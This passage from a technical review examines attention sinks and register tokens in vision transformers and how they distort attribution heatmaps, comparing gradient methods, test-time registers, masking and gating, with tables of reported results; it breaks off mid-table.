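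LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. It treats the attention weights, the standard deviation in layer normalisation and the gates in activation functions as constants. It also halves the gradient through each branch when a layer multiplies two branches together. The amount of computation hardly changes.

The main test deleted the patches with the highest attribution first from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and a faster fall in accuracy gave a higher score. The correction raised the average score of FullGrad+, which adds up contributions from every layer, from 40.6 to 64.2 across seven models, most of them large. Gradient-weighted attention improved only from 48.7 to 51.5 on the six models that support it. In EVA2-S, leaving out the layer-normalisation correction lowered FullGrad+ from 71.7 to 49.9, close to the 48.0 it scored without any correction.

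Mehri and colleagues call the improvement universal, but their tables contain exceptions. For one Grad-CAM variant on a huge DeiT-III model, agreement with object outlines fell from 60.3 to 46.7.

The tests don't measure sinks. Holding attention constant sends all credit through the value vectors, so a null sink should get little. FullGrad+ also includes contributions from the middle layers, where a broadcast sink gets credit for information it gathered elsewhere. Using only the input's contributions ties each score to its own pixels, but with the same correction, this version scored 45.1 on the deletion test, far below the 64.2 for all layers.

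### Patch-grid artefacts and DAVE

Pixel-level gradient maps of vision transformers often show a grid, partly because the model applies the same projection to every patch. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer as an input-dependent linear operation, $F(X) = L(X)X + B$. Its derivative then has two parts:

$$DF = L(X) + \big(DL(X)\big)X .$$

The first term is the operation the layer applies to this input, and the second is how that operation would change if the input changed. DAVE drops the second term because tiny changes to the image can change it greatly. In practice, DAVE treats attention weights, normalisation statistics and gates as constants, much as LibraGrad does.

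To remove the grid pattern from the attribution map, DAVE rotates the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, adds faint noise, computes the map and rotates the map back. Averaging 50 such maps blurs patterns fixed to the patch grid and keeps those that move with the object.

On DeiT-III-B, the map's brightest point lay on the object in 65.8% of cases for DAVE, 53.8% for the relevance method AttnLRP and 34.6% for LeGrad. The share of the map's weight inside the object's box differed less, at 82.4% for DAVE and 81.9% for the method of Chefer and colleagues. On ViT-B, this share was higher for their method (80.8%) than for DAVE (78.6%).

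Wróbel and colleagues show an example in which rotating an image by 5 degrees and shifting it 20 pixels sideways and 8 pixels down noticeably changed the maps from LeGrad and AttnLRP, while DAVE's stayed consistent. Some of the change may be faithful to the model, since a shift that isn't a multiple of the 16-pixel patch width puts different parts of the object into each patch.

Averaging maps over rotated copies of an image should also blur sinks that stay at fixed positions. A corner patch of a 224-pixel image is about 147 pixels from the centre, so rotating the map back by 20 degrees moves a sink there by about three patches. A sink tied to a piece of plain background would rotate with the image, so it would remain after averaging.

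### Several calculations called Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, whose layers produce a stack of feature maps called channels. It weights each channel by its average gradient and adds the channels up. If $F_{ik}$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $i$, with $n$ positions in all, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad m_i = \Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F_{ik}\Big)^{+}.$$

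In a transformer, $F$ can be any of several tensors, including normalised tokens, attention weights, head outputs and MLP outputs. Wall, Wang and colleagues audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers (*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, 2026). They found 13 distinct adaptations. Only 26 papers justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that did, and 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. For a single ViT-B/16, varying the layer, tensor and gradient weighting can produce well over 100 different maps.

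Wall and colleagues drew many of these maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog and others the surroundings. Some final-layer maps were nearly blank because the classifier uses only the class token, so the patches' final states get no gradient. An author who reports only "Grad-CAM" could have picked the most convincing map, knowingly or not.

The ambiguity also affects published comparisons. On the deletion test described above, Chefer and colleagues report 34.1 for Grad-CAM on ViT-Base. *LeGrad* reports 26.9 for Grad-CAM and 33.5 for "AttentionCAM", which weights attention maps by their gradients and appears to be nearly the same as what Chefer and colleagues call Grad-CAM.

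The choice of tensor probably matters for sinks as well. If $F$ holds tokens before layer normalisation, a patch whose norm is ten times that of its neighbours can get a score ten times as high, even when their vectors point in the same direction. Taking $F$ after normalisation removes most of that difference.

### Gradients compared with forward passes

Gradient methods need the model's weights and extra memory for the backward pass. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all can reduce that memory to grow with the square root of the number of layers. Rollout and value weighting also need access to the model's internals. If a service returns only class scores, only masking methods such as RISE remain.

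Gradient methods are usually much faster than masking. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, an explanation took 0.45 seconds with raw attention, 0.71 with DEX-AR and 11.8 with RISE. DAVE loses much of this advantage because it needs 50 forward and backward passes.

The clearest benefit of these methods over attention maps is that they are sensitive to the class. Jo and colleagues compared each method's maps for the predicted class and its strongest competitor on 800 images. Their printed formula for the difference between the two maps is $1 - \rho/2$, where $\rho$ is the maps' rank correlation. This formula can't produce the zeros in their results, but $(1-\rho)/2$ can. If they used the second formula, 0 means identical rankings and 0.5 means unrelated ones.

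| Method | Class sensitivity, ViT-Base | Class sensitivity, ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.027 | 0.092 |
| LeGrad | 0.146 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.262 | 0.355 |

On ViT-Base, the two maps from gradient-weighted attention therefore have a correlation of about 0.95. The method is class-specific in principle but barely so in this test. Grad-CAM's higher score isn't necessarily better, because random maps would score about 0.5 and the strongest competitor is often a similar class, such as another breed of dog, that should share much of the same evidence.

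## Register tokens that absorb surplus attention

An attribution method can correct a map for sinks, but the sinks stay in the network. Register tokens change where sinks form, so that a register, rather than a background patch, can serve as a sink. Because a register has no place on the patch grid, it leaves no bright spot on the heatmap. Developers can train a model with registers from the start or add them to one that is already trained.

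### Training with registers

Darcet and colleagues brought registers to vision transformers in 2023, adapting an idea from the Memory Transformer, a 2020 translation model. The model adds the registers to the sequence right after the patch embedding. Like the class token, each register starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image and takes part in attention in every layer. The model discards the registers after the last layer. The training objective doesn't refer to them, so any use the network makes of them is learned from training on the task.

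The team trained three models from scratch, with and without registers: a supervised DeiT-III-B, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2-L. With registers, none of the three had high-norm patches at the output. In DINOv2, the high norms had moved entirely into the registers, along with much of the content of those patches. A probe on a single high-norm patch identified aircraft models with 73.3% accuracy in the model without registers, and a probe on the register reached 71.1% in the model with one. Accuracy on ordinary patches hardly changed (15.5% without a register, 14.5% with one).

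The team trained DINOv2-L with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers to choose how many to use. One was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps. Segmentation and depth estimation did best with an intermediate number, while ImageNet accuracy improved with more. They chose four, which adds less than 2% to the computation, compared with as much as 6% for sixteen.

The table shows each result without and with four registers. Object discovery is the percentage of Pascal VOC 2007 photographs in which LOST locates an object correctly.

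| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation overlap | Depth error (lower is better) | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Most of the changes are small. The large ones are in object discovery, which depends directly on smooth feature maps, but DINOv2 still scores below the 61.9 that LOST reached with the original DINO.

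OpenCLIP got slightly worse at object discovery with registers because the team ran LOST on this model's value vectors. On an example image, maps made from the keys and queries had background spots that registers removed, but the map made from the values was clean with or without registers. The value projection seems to map the outliers to almost zero, as it would for null sinks. If that holds generally, value weighting should already remove many of OpenCLIP's sinks from a heatmap.

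Baxevanakis and colleagues later compared the published DINOv2 models and found that those with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate on ImageNet at all four sizes. The small and base models gained about as much as the giant one, although they had no high-norm patches to remove. Their gain must come from something else, perhaps the extra capacity or a different training run. A much larger industrial model, described in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), gained 0.3% on ImageNet and 0.8% on a video classification test with registers.

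### Finding the register neurons

Few people can retrain a large model from scratch to get a cleaner heatmap. Jiang and colleagues found a way to add a register to a trained model without further training. Their method relies on what they call register neurons, a handful of neurons in the MLPs that they found create the high-norm tokens. A neuron here is one component of an MLP's hidden layer, with a separate activation for every token.

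To find these neurons, they run $M$ images through the model and record the set $O_I$ of high-norm patches in each image $I$. They then average the activation $a_n(I,p)$ of every neuron $n$ over those patches:

$$\bar a_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{I} \frac{1}{|O_I|}\sum_{p \in O_I} a_n(I, p).$$

The search covers only the layers up to the point where high norms appear, and it keeps the neurons with the highest averages. It kept 10 neurons for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and 45 for DINOv2-L, where it covered layers up to 17. The high-norm patches in DINOv2-L are identified in the second-to-last layer because the norms drop in the last one.

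The edit itself takes place during the forward pass:

1. Add one token to the input, with all its components set to zero.
2. At each register neuron, find the highest activation among all the tokens.
3. Give the added token that activation, and set the neuron's activation to zero for every other token.
4. Run the rest of the network as usual and discard the added token at the end.

The high norm then forms on the added token, and attention shifts to that token. Starting the token from random noise or the average patch gave almost the same results as starting it from zero.

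Two controls show that the choice of neurons matters. Moving the activations of randomly chosen neurons did not move the high norms, and neither did copying the register neurons' high activations into random neurons. The effect therefore depends on what the register neurons write into the token. The added token is also needed, because zeroing the register neurons for all tokens reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet without task-specific training by about 20%.

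The same edit can place a high norm on a chosen patch, which shows what a patch loses when it becomes a sink. Misleading words written on photographed objects fooled CLIP 50.5% of the time. Moving the high norms onto the patches with the text reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text (7.6%). In an unedited model, a sink that lands on something important could hide it from the classifier in the same way.

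### Results of test-time registers

In DINOv2-L, adding a register at test time removed the bright background spots from the last-layer attention map. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3% and segmentation overlap rose only from 48.2% to 49.1%, but object discovery rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of the version trained with registers. OpenCLIP's object discovery again barely changed.

Jiang and colleagues also cut the last-layer attention maps into foreground and background and compared them with outlined objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs.

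| Model | Mean overlap | Mean average precision | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 38.3 | 80.6 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2-L, test-time register | 38.9 | 81.1 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2-L, trained registers | 33.9 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 79.2 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 40.0 | 82.1 | 74.2 |

The improvement for DINOv2 is much smaller than the change in the map's appearance suggests. Trained registers raised pixel accuracy but lowered overlap and precision. The model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so the registers may not be the only cause. These scores measure how well a map outlines the object, which a map can do without being faithful.

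The method also works inside a vision-language model. To see which part of a photograph an answer came from, people often plot the attention from the answer's token to the image tokens, averaged over the language model's layers and heads. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, the sinks in the CLIP image encoder show up as bright spots in this map. The team found 100 register neurons among the encoder's roughly 100,000, moved their activations to an added token, and did not pass that token on to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. In the examples shown, the spots disappeared, and one cleaned map revealed that the model's attention was on the wrong person when it was asked about the "man closest to us". Finding such errors is useful, but the evidence for better text-to-image attribution consists of examples, with no measurement of how often the maps are right.

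Some models need more than one round of the procedure to reduce outliers. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that this is true of the SigLIP 2 pipeline it studied, because the outliers there have two separate sources.

Adding an extra token to a trained network may not be enough to move its sinks. Li and colleagues added one register to the image generator FLUX.1 and trained it while keeping the network frozen. The patch that was most often the strongest sink ranked first 12.95% of the time before the change and 12.44% after. Test-time registers avoid this problem because they move the activations that create the sink.

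### Registers by self-distillation

*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method between full training and editing. It starts with two copies of a trained model, a teacher that stays frozen and a student that gets 16 new registers. The student learns to reproduce a cleaned-up version of the teacher's patch features.

The cleaning relies on artifacts not moving with the image. The teacher processes ten versions of each photograph, one unchanged and the others shifted by whole patches or mirrored. The method then realigns the features with the original photograph and averages them, so an artifact that lands somewhere different each time fades. An artifact that follows a particular part of the background would survive, as it would in DAVE's averaging over rotated copies.

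With $t$ for the averaged teacher features and $s$ for the student's, the loss is

$$1 - \cos(t, s) + \mathrm{MSE}(t, s),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. It needs no labels. Training updates only the registers, the position embeddings, the patch embedding and the last attention layer. A single register brought a large improvement in the match with the teacher's cleaned features, and going from 4 to 8 or 16 added little.

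For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, the average overlap on eight segmentation tests with free-text labels rose from 32.2% to 41.9%. On DINOv2, the gains were under one point, and an earlier denoising method that assumes artifacts stay in fixed positions did slightly better at segmentation. Chen and colleagues conclude that artifacts do stay in fixed positions in DINOv2 but not in CLIP. Their conclusion about DINOv2 fits a smaller model, where sink positions were found to be fixed, but not the larger models, where they depend on the image.

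They also report that artifacts in CLIP and OpenCLIP usually have lower norms than the surrounding patches, whereas other teams found high norms in OpenCLIP. The choice of features may explain the difference. Their CLIP student outputs the last layer's value vectors, which have small norms for null sinks.

These tests evaluate patch features, not the class token's attention map. Distilled models and models retrained with registers also have different weights from the original, so their heatmaps may not apply to an original model that is already deployed. A test-time register leaves the weights unchanged but slightly alters the computation, so it is worth checking that the prediction stays the same.

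### Registers in current models

Four registers have become a common default. DINOv3 has four, and Siméoni and colleagues compared them with the learned key and value described earlier and with gates on the values. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a redesign of the supervised vision transformer, uses four at every size from 22 million to 449 million parameters.

Plain registers made ViT-5 slightly worse, apparently because it encodes position with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each patch's query and key by angles that depend on the patch's place in the grid. A register without a rotation matches patches with small rotations better than other patches, so its attention depends needlessly on position. ViT-5 therefore gives the registers their own rotation, with a much higher frequency base than the patches use.

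| Registers in ViT-5 | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.04 | 84.02 | 84.61 |
| Without rotation | 81.95 | 83.90 | 84.37 |
| Rotated, same frequency base as patches | 82.05 | 84.00 | 84.59 |
| Rotated, higher frequency base | 82.16 | 84.16 | 84.86 |

The differences in ImageNet accuracy are all at most half a point. ViT-5's attention maps look much cleaner than DeiT-III's, but the team credits the registers and the rotary embeddings together, and the maps don't show how much each contributed.

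In the robotics project *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, the same few cells were at first bright in every camera and frame, and the average maps of different episodes had a correlation of 0.97. The team then added eight registers to each camera's encoder, along with other extra tokens and a learned sink in every attention layer of the robot's two transformers. After further training, the maps followed the objects and the grippers. Here too, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the registers. The team describes the numbers it chose as fairly arbitrary.

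### Clean maps that mislead

When an attention sink moves from a patch of sky to a register, the class token still attends to it. The heatmap no longer shows this because the usual procedure drops the registers and rescales the patches' attention weights to sum to 100%. Lappe and Giese asked whether the remaining patch attention still explains the model's output.

The usual reading of a last-layer map depends on what they call the patch integration assumption: the model's representation of the whole image is a weighted average of the patch features, with the class token's attention as the weights. With registers, the class token also receives a second sum. Leaving out its attention to itself,

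$$o_C = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} A_{Ci} v_i}_{\text{on the map}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} A_{Cj} v_j}_{\text{not on the map}}.$$

If the second sum dominates, the map describes a minor part of what the class token received.

In the last layer of DINOv2 models with four registers, tested on COCO photographs, the class token attended mostly to patches in the small and base models. In the large and giant models, it gave more attention to the registers. The giant model varied greatly between images, attending mainly to patches in some and almost ignoring them in others, so an average share is a poor guide to a particular heatmap.

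A large attention share could still contribute little if the registers' value vectors were short. To check, Lappe and Giese set the class token's attention to all registers to zero in the last layer, which leaves an output based only on patches. They also did the reverse. They then compared each version with the full output using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors arrange the same images in the same way. With one row per image in $X$ and $Y$, and the mean of each column subtracted,

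$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}.$$

The matrix $XX^{\top}$ holds the similarity of every pair of images. CKA is 1 if $X$ and $Y$ give the same similarities up to scale.

| DINOv2 with registers | Last-layer attention | Patch-only output compared with the full output | One-shot classification from patches only |
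|---|---|---|---|
| Small and base | Mostly to patches | Almost perfect match | No breakdown |
| Large | More to registers | Weaker match | Poor |
| Giant | More to registers, varying widely by image | Poor match, worse than the register-only output | Poor |

For the one-shot test in the last column, they trained a classifier on the full output for one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested it on the patch-only output for another photograph from each class. It performed poorly for the two larger models. This is only limited evidence that the patch-only output lacks class information, since a classifier trained on one kind of output can fail on another simply because the vectors have shifted. Training a new classifier on the patch-only output would show whether the information is missing or only arranged differently.

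In the most striking example, the giant model with registers gives a clean attention map for a photograph, but the cosine similarity between the patch-only output and the full output is −0.0092, so the two vectors are almost at right angles. The gap is smaller for some other images.

The cosine on its own can exaggerate the problem. Suppose the patches contribute a vector of length 1, and the registers contribute a vector of length 100 that is at right angles to it and the same for every image. The cosine between the patch part and the total is about 0.01, even though every difference between images comes from the patches. CKA is less affected because it subtracts the mean, which removes any constant contribution. But when attention to the registers varies between images, as it does in the giant model, even a constant value vector gets a different weight each time, and that variation remains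 after centring.

### The class token's own skip connection

Taking the registers away does not solve the problem, because the class token can play the same role. Its skip connection carries its old content past the attention step, so the full sum is

$$z'_C = z_C + A_{CC} v_C + \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} A_{Ci} v_i .$$

An attention map does not show the first term. Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the skip and patch contributions in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. Both contributed substantially in the three smaller sizes, but the skip connection dominated in the giant model. The patch-only output again represented the full output poorly in the larger models, as measured by CKA.

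They also followed the class token through the layers. In the three smaller models, it changes sharply at the last layer, where it takes in the final patch features. In the giant model, it changes gradually and is close to its final state before the last layer, which makes only small corrections. A last-layer map of that model therefore shows where those corrections came from and misses the evidence for the label, which arrived in earlier layers.

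Lappe and Giese suspect that very large models have enough capacity to finish the image representation early and then store it in whatever tokens are available, whether background patches, registers or the class token. They recommend building future models without registers or a class token in the hidden layers, and training the patches directly to stay free of artifacts. They did not train such a model and leave open whether it would classify images as accurately.

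### How far the objection reaches

For the small and base models, which include many in everyday use, last-layer attention accounts for most of what the class token receives. But in DINOv2, models of these sizes had no high-norm patches even without registers. The large and giant models, whose maps look worst without registers, have the least reliable maps once registers are added.

A good match in a small model also concerns tokens rather than pixels. In the supervised model that Shi and colleagues tested, registers removed the high norms, but the object-location score Point-in-Box fell from 42.7 to 41.5. They take this as evidence that high norms are a late symptom and that moving them to registers leaves the cause in place. A clean map can therefore be faithful to the last layer and still highlight the wrong pixels.

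The mean-substitution experiments could be used to defend registers, because if registers mainly add a constant, the patches may matter more than their attention shares indicate. But those experiments fixed the registers throughout the network, whereas Lappe and Giese changed only the last layer of a network that had run normally. Their result is therefore more relevant to readers of a last-layer map, who want to know where the class token got its information in that forward pass.

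The tests also cover only one family of models and one layer, and they don't include DINOv3, ViT-5 or test-time registers. The same question arises for test-time registers because they receive the attention that the class token would otherwise give to the sink patches.

The information in a register comes from patches, through attention in earlier layers. Attention rollout can trace it back to those patches if one drops the registers only at the end, but removing patches at the input is the better check on a large model with registers.

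### What to report with the map

An attention map from a model with registers should be shown with the shares of attention that go to the class token, the registers and the patches, because rescaling the map hides them. Suppose the class token gives 6% of its last-layer attention to itself, 71% to the registers and 23% to the patches, and the brightest patch gets 2%. After rescaling, that patch has 9% of the map, and a reader can't tell that the whole map covers less than a quarter of the attention. The shares should be for the image shown, since they can vary a lot between images.

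Attention shares leave out the value vectors and the skip connection, so it also helps to report the lengths of the three contributions to the class token: the patch sum, the register sum and the skip connection. The two sums should include the output projection and any learned scaling, because the model applies both before adding the skip connection. Measuring these lengths takes only one forward pass. Because the contributions can cancel, it is also useful to compare the patch-only and full outputs over a few hundred images. This comparison is needed only once per model.

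The caption should also give the model's size, the number of registers, and whether they were present during training or added later. If they were added later, it should indicate whether the edited model still makes the original prediction for that image. When the patch share is small or the patch-only output doesn't match the full output, the picture should be labeled "last-layer attention to patches", and any claim about which regions determined the class needs a removal test.

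## Gates and restrictions that keep sinks from forming

Registers move sinks to a new location, while changes to attention or training can remove part of the reason sinks form. Users can block patch-to-class attention in a model that is already trained, but most of the other changes require training from scratch.

### Blocking patch-to-class attention

Ma and colleagues trace much of the trouble in DINOv2 to patches that attend heavily to the class token. They propose three repairs, which all set patch-to-class attention to zero in every layer at inference. The class token can still attend to the patches.

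Masking, the simplest repair, only closes the pathway that lets sinks form. It needs no data and leaves the weights unchanged. But the network learned those weights with the pathway open, so closing it after training can't undo all the damage.

A second repair, which the team calls surgery, also corrects the patches' value vectors. It uses 500 ImageNet photographs to find directions that are unusually strong in the class token's own value vector. For a head with value projection $W$, whose columns are $w_j$, the search works as follows:

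1. Run a photograph through the model and take the class token's normalised vector $x$ and its value $e = Wx = \sum_j x_j w_j$.
2. Score each column by its contribution to that value, $s_j = \max(0,\; x_j\, w_j \cdot e)$.
3. Add up the scores over all 500 photographs and keep only the columns whose totals are extreme outliers.
4. Of these, select the few that stood out in the most photographs (at most three per head) and scale them to length one.

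Without the cut at zero, the scores in step 2 would add up to $\lVert e\rVert^2$, so each one measures a column's share of the value's squared length. With the selected directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, surgery changes the value $z$ of every patch to

$$\tilde z = z - \alpha D\,[D^{\top} z]_+ ,$$

where the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. It does this only in the layers where patches read most from the class token, such as layers 13 to 16 in DINOv2-L.

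If there is one direction and $z$ has a positive component $c$ along it, surgery changes that component to $(1-\alpha)c$, so $\alpha = 1$ would remove it exactly. The team used $\alpha = 2$ for DINOv2-L, 3.8 for DINOv2-g and 7 for OpenCLIP. By this formula, all three values reverse the component, and in OpenCLIP the reversed component is six times as large as the original.

The third repair fine-tunes the whole image encoder with a penalty on the excess kurtosis of patch-to-class attention. Excess kurtosis measures how much rare, extreme values dominate a distribution. If one of 256 patches gives the class token a large weight and the rest give none, the excess kurtosis is about 251. With ten such patches it is about 21, and with 128 it is negative, which the penalty counts as zero. The size of the large weight makes almost no difference. The penalty therefore applies when a few patches give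 the class token much more weight than the rest do, but it would be zero for a model in which half the patches did so.

Fine-tuning DINOv2-L took only 1,000 updates with 512 photographs each. A second term in the loss kept the class token's output close to the original model's. For OpenCLIP, the team continued the usual training for ten passes over two million image-caption pairs.

### Results for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP

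The table compares the repairs with registers on DINOv2. Object discovery is the percentage of Pascal VOC 2007 photographs in which TokenCut, a method that groups similar patch features, finds an object. Map overlap measures how closely the class token's last-layer attention, thresholded at its mean, matches outlined objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs.

| Version | Object discovery, L | Map overlap, L | Object discovery, g | Map overlap, g |
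|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1 | 55.2 | 52.4 | 47.4 |
| Masking | 61.7 | 59.3 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| Masking and surgery | 66.3 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| Masking and fine-tuning | 65.7 | 64.8 | – | – |
| Test-time register | 64.6 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 50.5 |
| Trained registers | 65.6 | 52.0 | 64.8 | 61.4 |

Masking helps the giant model much more than the large one, which fits the earlier finding that closing the pathway almost eliminated high norms in DINOv2-g but not in DINOv2-L. In the example pictures for DINOv2-L, some bright background patches remain after surgery.

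The overlap scores probably exaggerate the improvement in DINOv2-L, because removing a few bright peaks lowers the mean and puts more of the object above the threshold, even if the ranking of the other patches stays the same. Mean average precision depends on the ranking, not on a single threshold. For DINOv2-L, it rose from 85.4 to 85.8 with masking and fell to 84.9 with fine-tuning. For DINOv2-g, it rose from 83.9 to 87.6 with surgery, so the ranking did improve in that model.

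The measured gain also depends on the test settings. Jiang and colleagues found that a test-time register raised the overlap for DINOv2-L by only 0.6 points, whereas Ma and colleagues measured a gain of 9.4 points from the same method.

The tests on OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 matched its patch features to class names. On Pascal VOC 2012, segmentation overlap rose from 33.4% to 40.5% with masking, 43.0% with surgery and 45.1% with fine-tuning. Surgery did worse than masking alone on four of the six datasets. Fine-tuning did best on all six, but the comparison didn't include a model trained for the same time without the penalty, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

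Masking lowered the norms of OpenCLIP's rogue patches only modestly. Even before masking, these patches drew little of the class token's final-layer attention, so OpenCLIP's last-layer map needed little repair. The improvement in segmentation must therefore come mostly from something other than reducing the high norms.

None of these tests measures classification accuracy, so any loss in accuracy is unknown. Anyone who masks a deployed model should check that it still makes the original prediction, because the class token reads from patches that have changed in every earlier layer.

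### Keeping the class token out of the early layers

Touvron, Cord and colleagues had already separated the class token from the patch tokens in *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021), for a different reason. In an ordinary vision transformer, the same weights have to guide attention between patches and summarise the image for the classifier, and they considered these aims contradictory. Their model, CaiT, first processes the patches alone. It then adds the class token, usually for two layers that update only that token, so the patches never attend to it.

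The design requires training from scratch but doesn't reduce accuracy. A standard 12-layer DeiT-S scored 79.9% on ImageNet. Ten patch layers followed by two class layers scored 80.3% with 13% less computation, and 12 patch layers followed by two class layers scored 80.8%.

CaiT also avoids one problem with last-layer maps. In the giant DINOv2, the class token collects most of its evidence before the last layer, so a last-layer map misses it. In CaiT, patches pass information to the class token only in the two class layers, so plotting both layers covers all of the transfer. In the examples Touvron and colleagues show, the first class layer attends to the object and the second more to its surroundings, so plotting only the last layer would show the less useful of the two maps.

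CaiT's patches still attend to one another for many layers before the class token is added, so they could develop sinks among themselves, as SigLIP's patches do without a class token.

*Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a milder separation. The class token and the patches stay in one sequence but have separate normalisation layers and, early in the network, separate query, key and value projections. Segmentation overlap rose by more than two points, while classification accuracy stayed strong.

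### Selecting patches by stability

To remedy lazy aggregation, Shi and colleagues propose LaSt-ViT, which replaces the class token's output with an average over selected patches. It selects the patches separately for each component, or channel, of the resulting vector, which represents the whole image.

The selection relies on a stability score. Let $x_{ij}$ be channel $j$ of patch $i$ after the last layer. The method treats the channels of a patch as a signal, smooths it with a low-pass filter to get $\hat x_{ij}$, and computes

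$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat x_{ij}}{|\hat x_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}, \qquad Q_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in I_K(j)} x_{ij},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and $I_K(j)$ contains the $K$ patches with the highest scores in channel $j$. The vector $Q$ then represents the image. Shi and colleagues expect object patches to vary less from channel to channel than background patches, and so to change less under smoothing.

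This reasoning is weak because the order of the channels in an ordinary transformer is arbitrary. Shuffling the channels and rearranging the weights to match would change the filter's result but not the network's output. Training with the new pooling can make the order meaningful, so it makes sense that the team applies the method during pretraining. The numerator also keeps its sign, so the score favours large positive values, much as taking the maximum over patches does.

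The team's own comparison on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 shows how much a plain maximum achieves:

| How the image vector is formed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation, VOC | Segmentation, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Maximum over patches | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| Stability, $K = 1$ | 53.5 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| Stability, $K = 49$ | 55.8 | 75.8 | 18.5 |
| Stability, $K = 98$ | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |
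| Stability, all 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

Taking the maximum gives most of the improvement on VOC but lowers accuracy by 2.7 points. Selecting by stability avoids that drop and does clearly better on COCO. When all 196 patches are used, nothing is selected and nearly all of the benefit disappears.

In a supervised ViT-B/32, selecting seven of the 49 patches gave 64.8% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for attention and 64.3% for a plain average. Selecting all 49 is mathematically the same as a plain average but scored 64.9%, so differences of half a point between these runs may mean nothing. Object location improved much more, from 14.1% with attention to 32.1% with seven patches.

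The object-location score Point-in-Box rose from about 45 to 69.7 for DINO and from 39.8 to 50.1 for CLIP. The higher scores are close to those of convolutional networks trained the same way.

LaSt-ViT changes what one should plot, since the final vector no longer comes from a row of attention weights. Shi and colleagues plot votes, the number of channels in which a patch was selected, and in their examples the patches with many votes lie on the object. Votes ignore the class being explained. But if a linear classifier with weights $u_j$ reads $Q$, the class score is a constant plus the sum of the patch scores

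$$m_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \,:\, i \in I_K(j)} u_j\, x_{ij}.$$

This map would be specific to a class, need one forward pass and account for the whole final step. It would still score tokens that have exchanged information in every earlier layer, so it could not by itself show which pixels mattered.

### Gates and a global pathway

A gate lets an attention head add nothing without sending its attention to a null sink. Fesser and colleagues multiply the heads' joined output $o_i$ for token $i$ by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the token's normalised vector $\tilde x_i$:

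$$o_i' = \sigma(W_g \tilde x_i + b_g) \odot o_i .$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Gates can't take over the work of broadcast sinks, so the team also adds a global pathway to each layer. It forms one weighted average of all tokens and returns it to each of them:

$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W_V \tilde x_j, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i + o_i + \gamma_i W_O\, g .$$

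The weights $\pi_j$ come from a softmax over learned scores and are the same for every receiving token. The gate $\gamma_i$ sets how much of the average $g$ token $i$ receives. Because $g$ has no position in the sequence, it can't appear as a column of high weights in the attention matrix.

Having the pathway doesn't make the network use it. In the toy broadcast task, the second layer still put 0.91 of its attention on one token after the team added the pathway. They therefore penalise the part of the attention update that all $n$ tokens share,

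$$\frac{n\,\lVert \bar o\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert o_i\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar o$ is the average update. This ratio is 1 if every token receives the same update and 0 if the updates cancel on average. With the penalty, the largest attention share fell to 0.06, and the error barely changed (0.144, compared with 0.140).

The team then trained four versions of ViT-Large on ImageNet with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method. The table gives sinks per image over 23 layers, accuracy and segmentation overlap in percent, and training time. The number of sinks on patches is the total minus those on the class token.

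| Version | Null sinks | Broadcast sinks | Sinks on patches | ImageNet | Segmentation, VOC | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 33 |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 1.86 | 61.0 | 59.5 | 37 |
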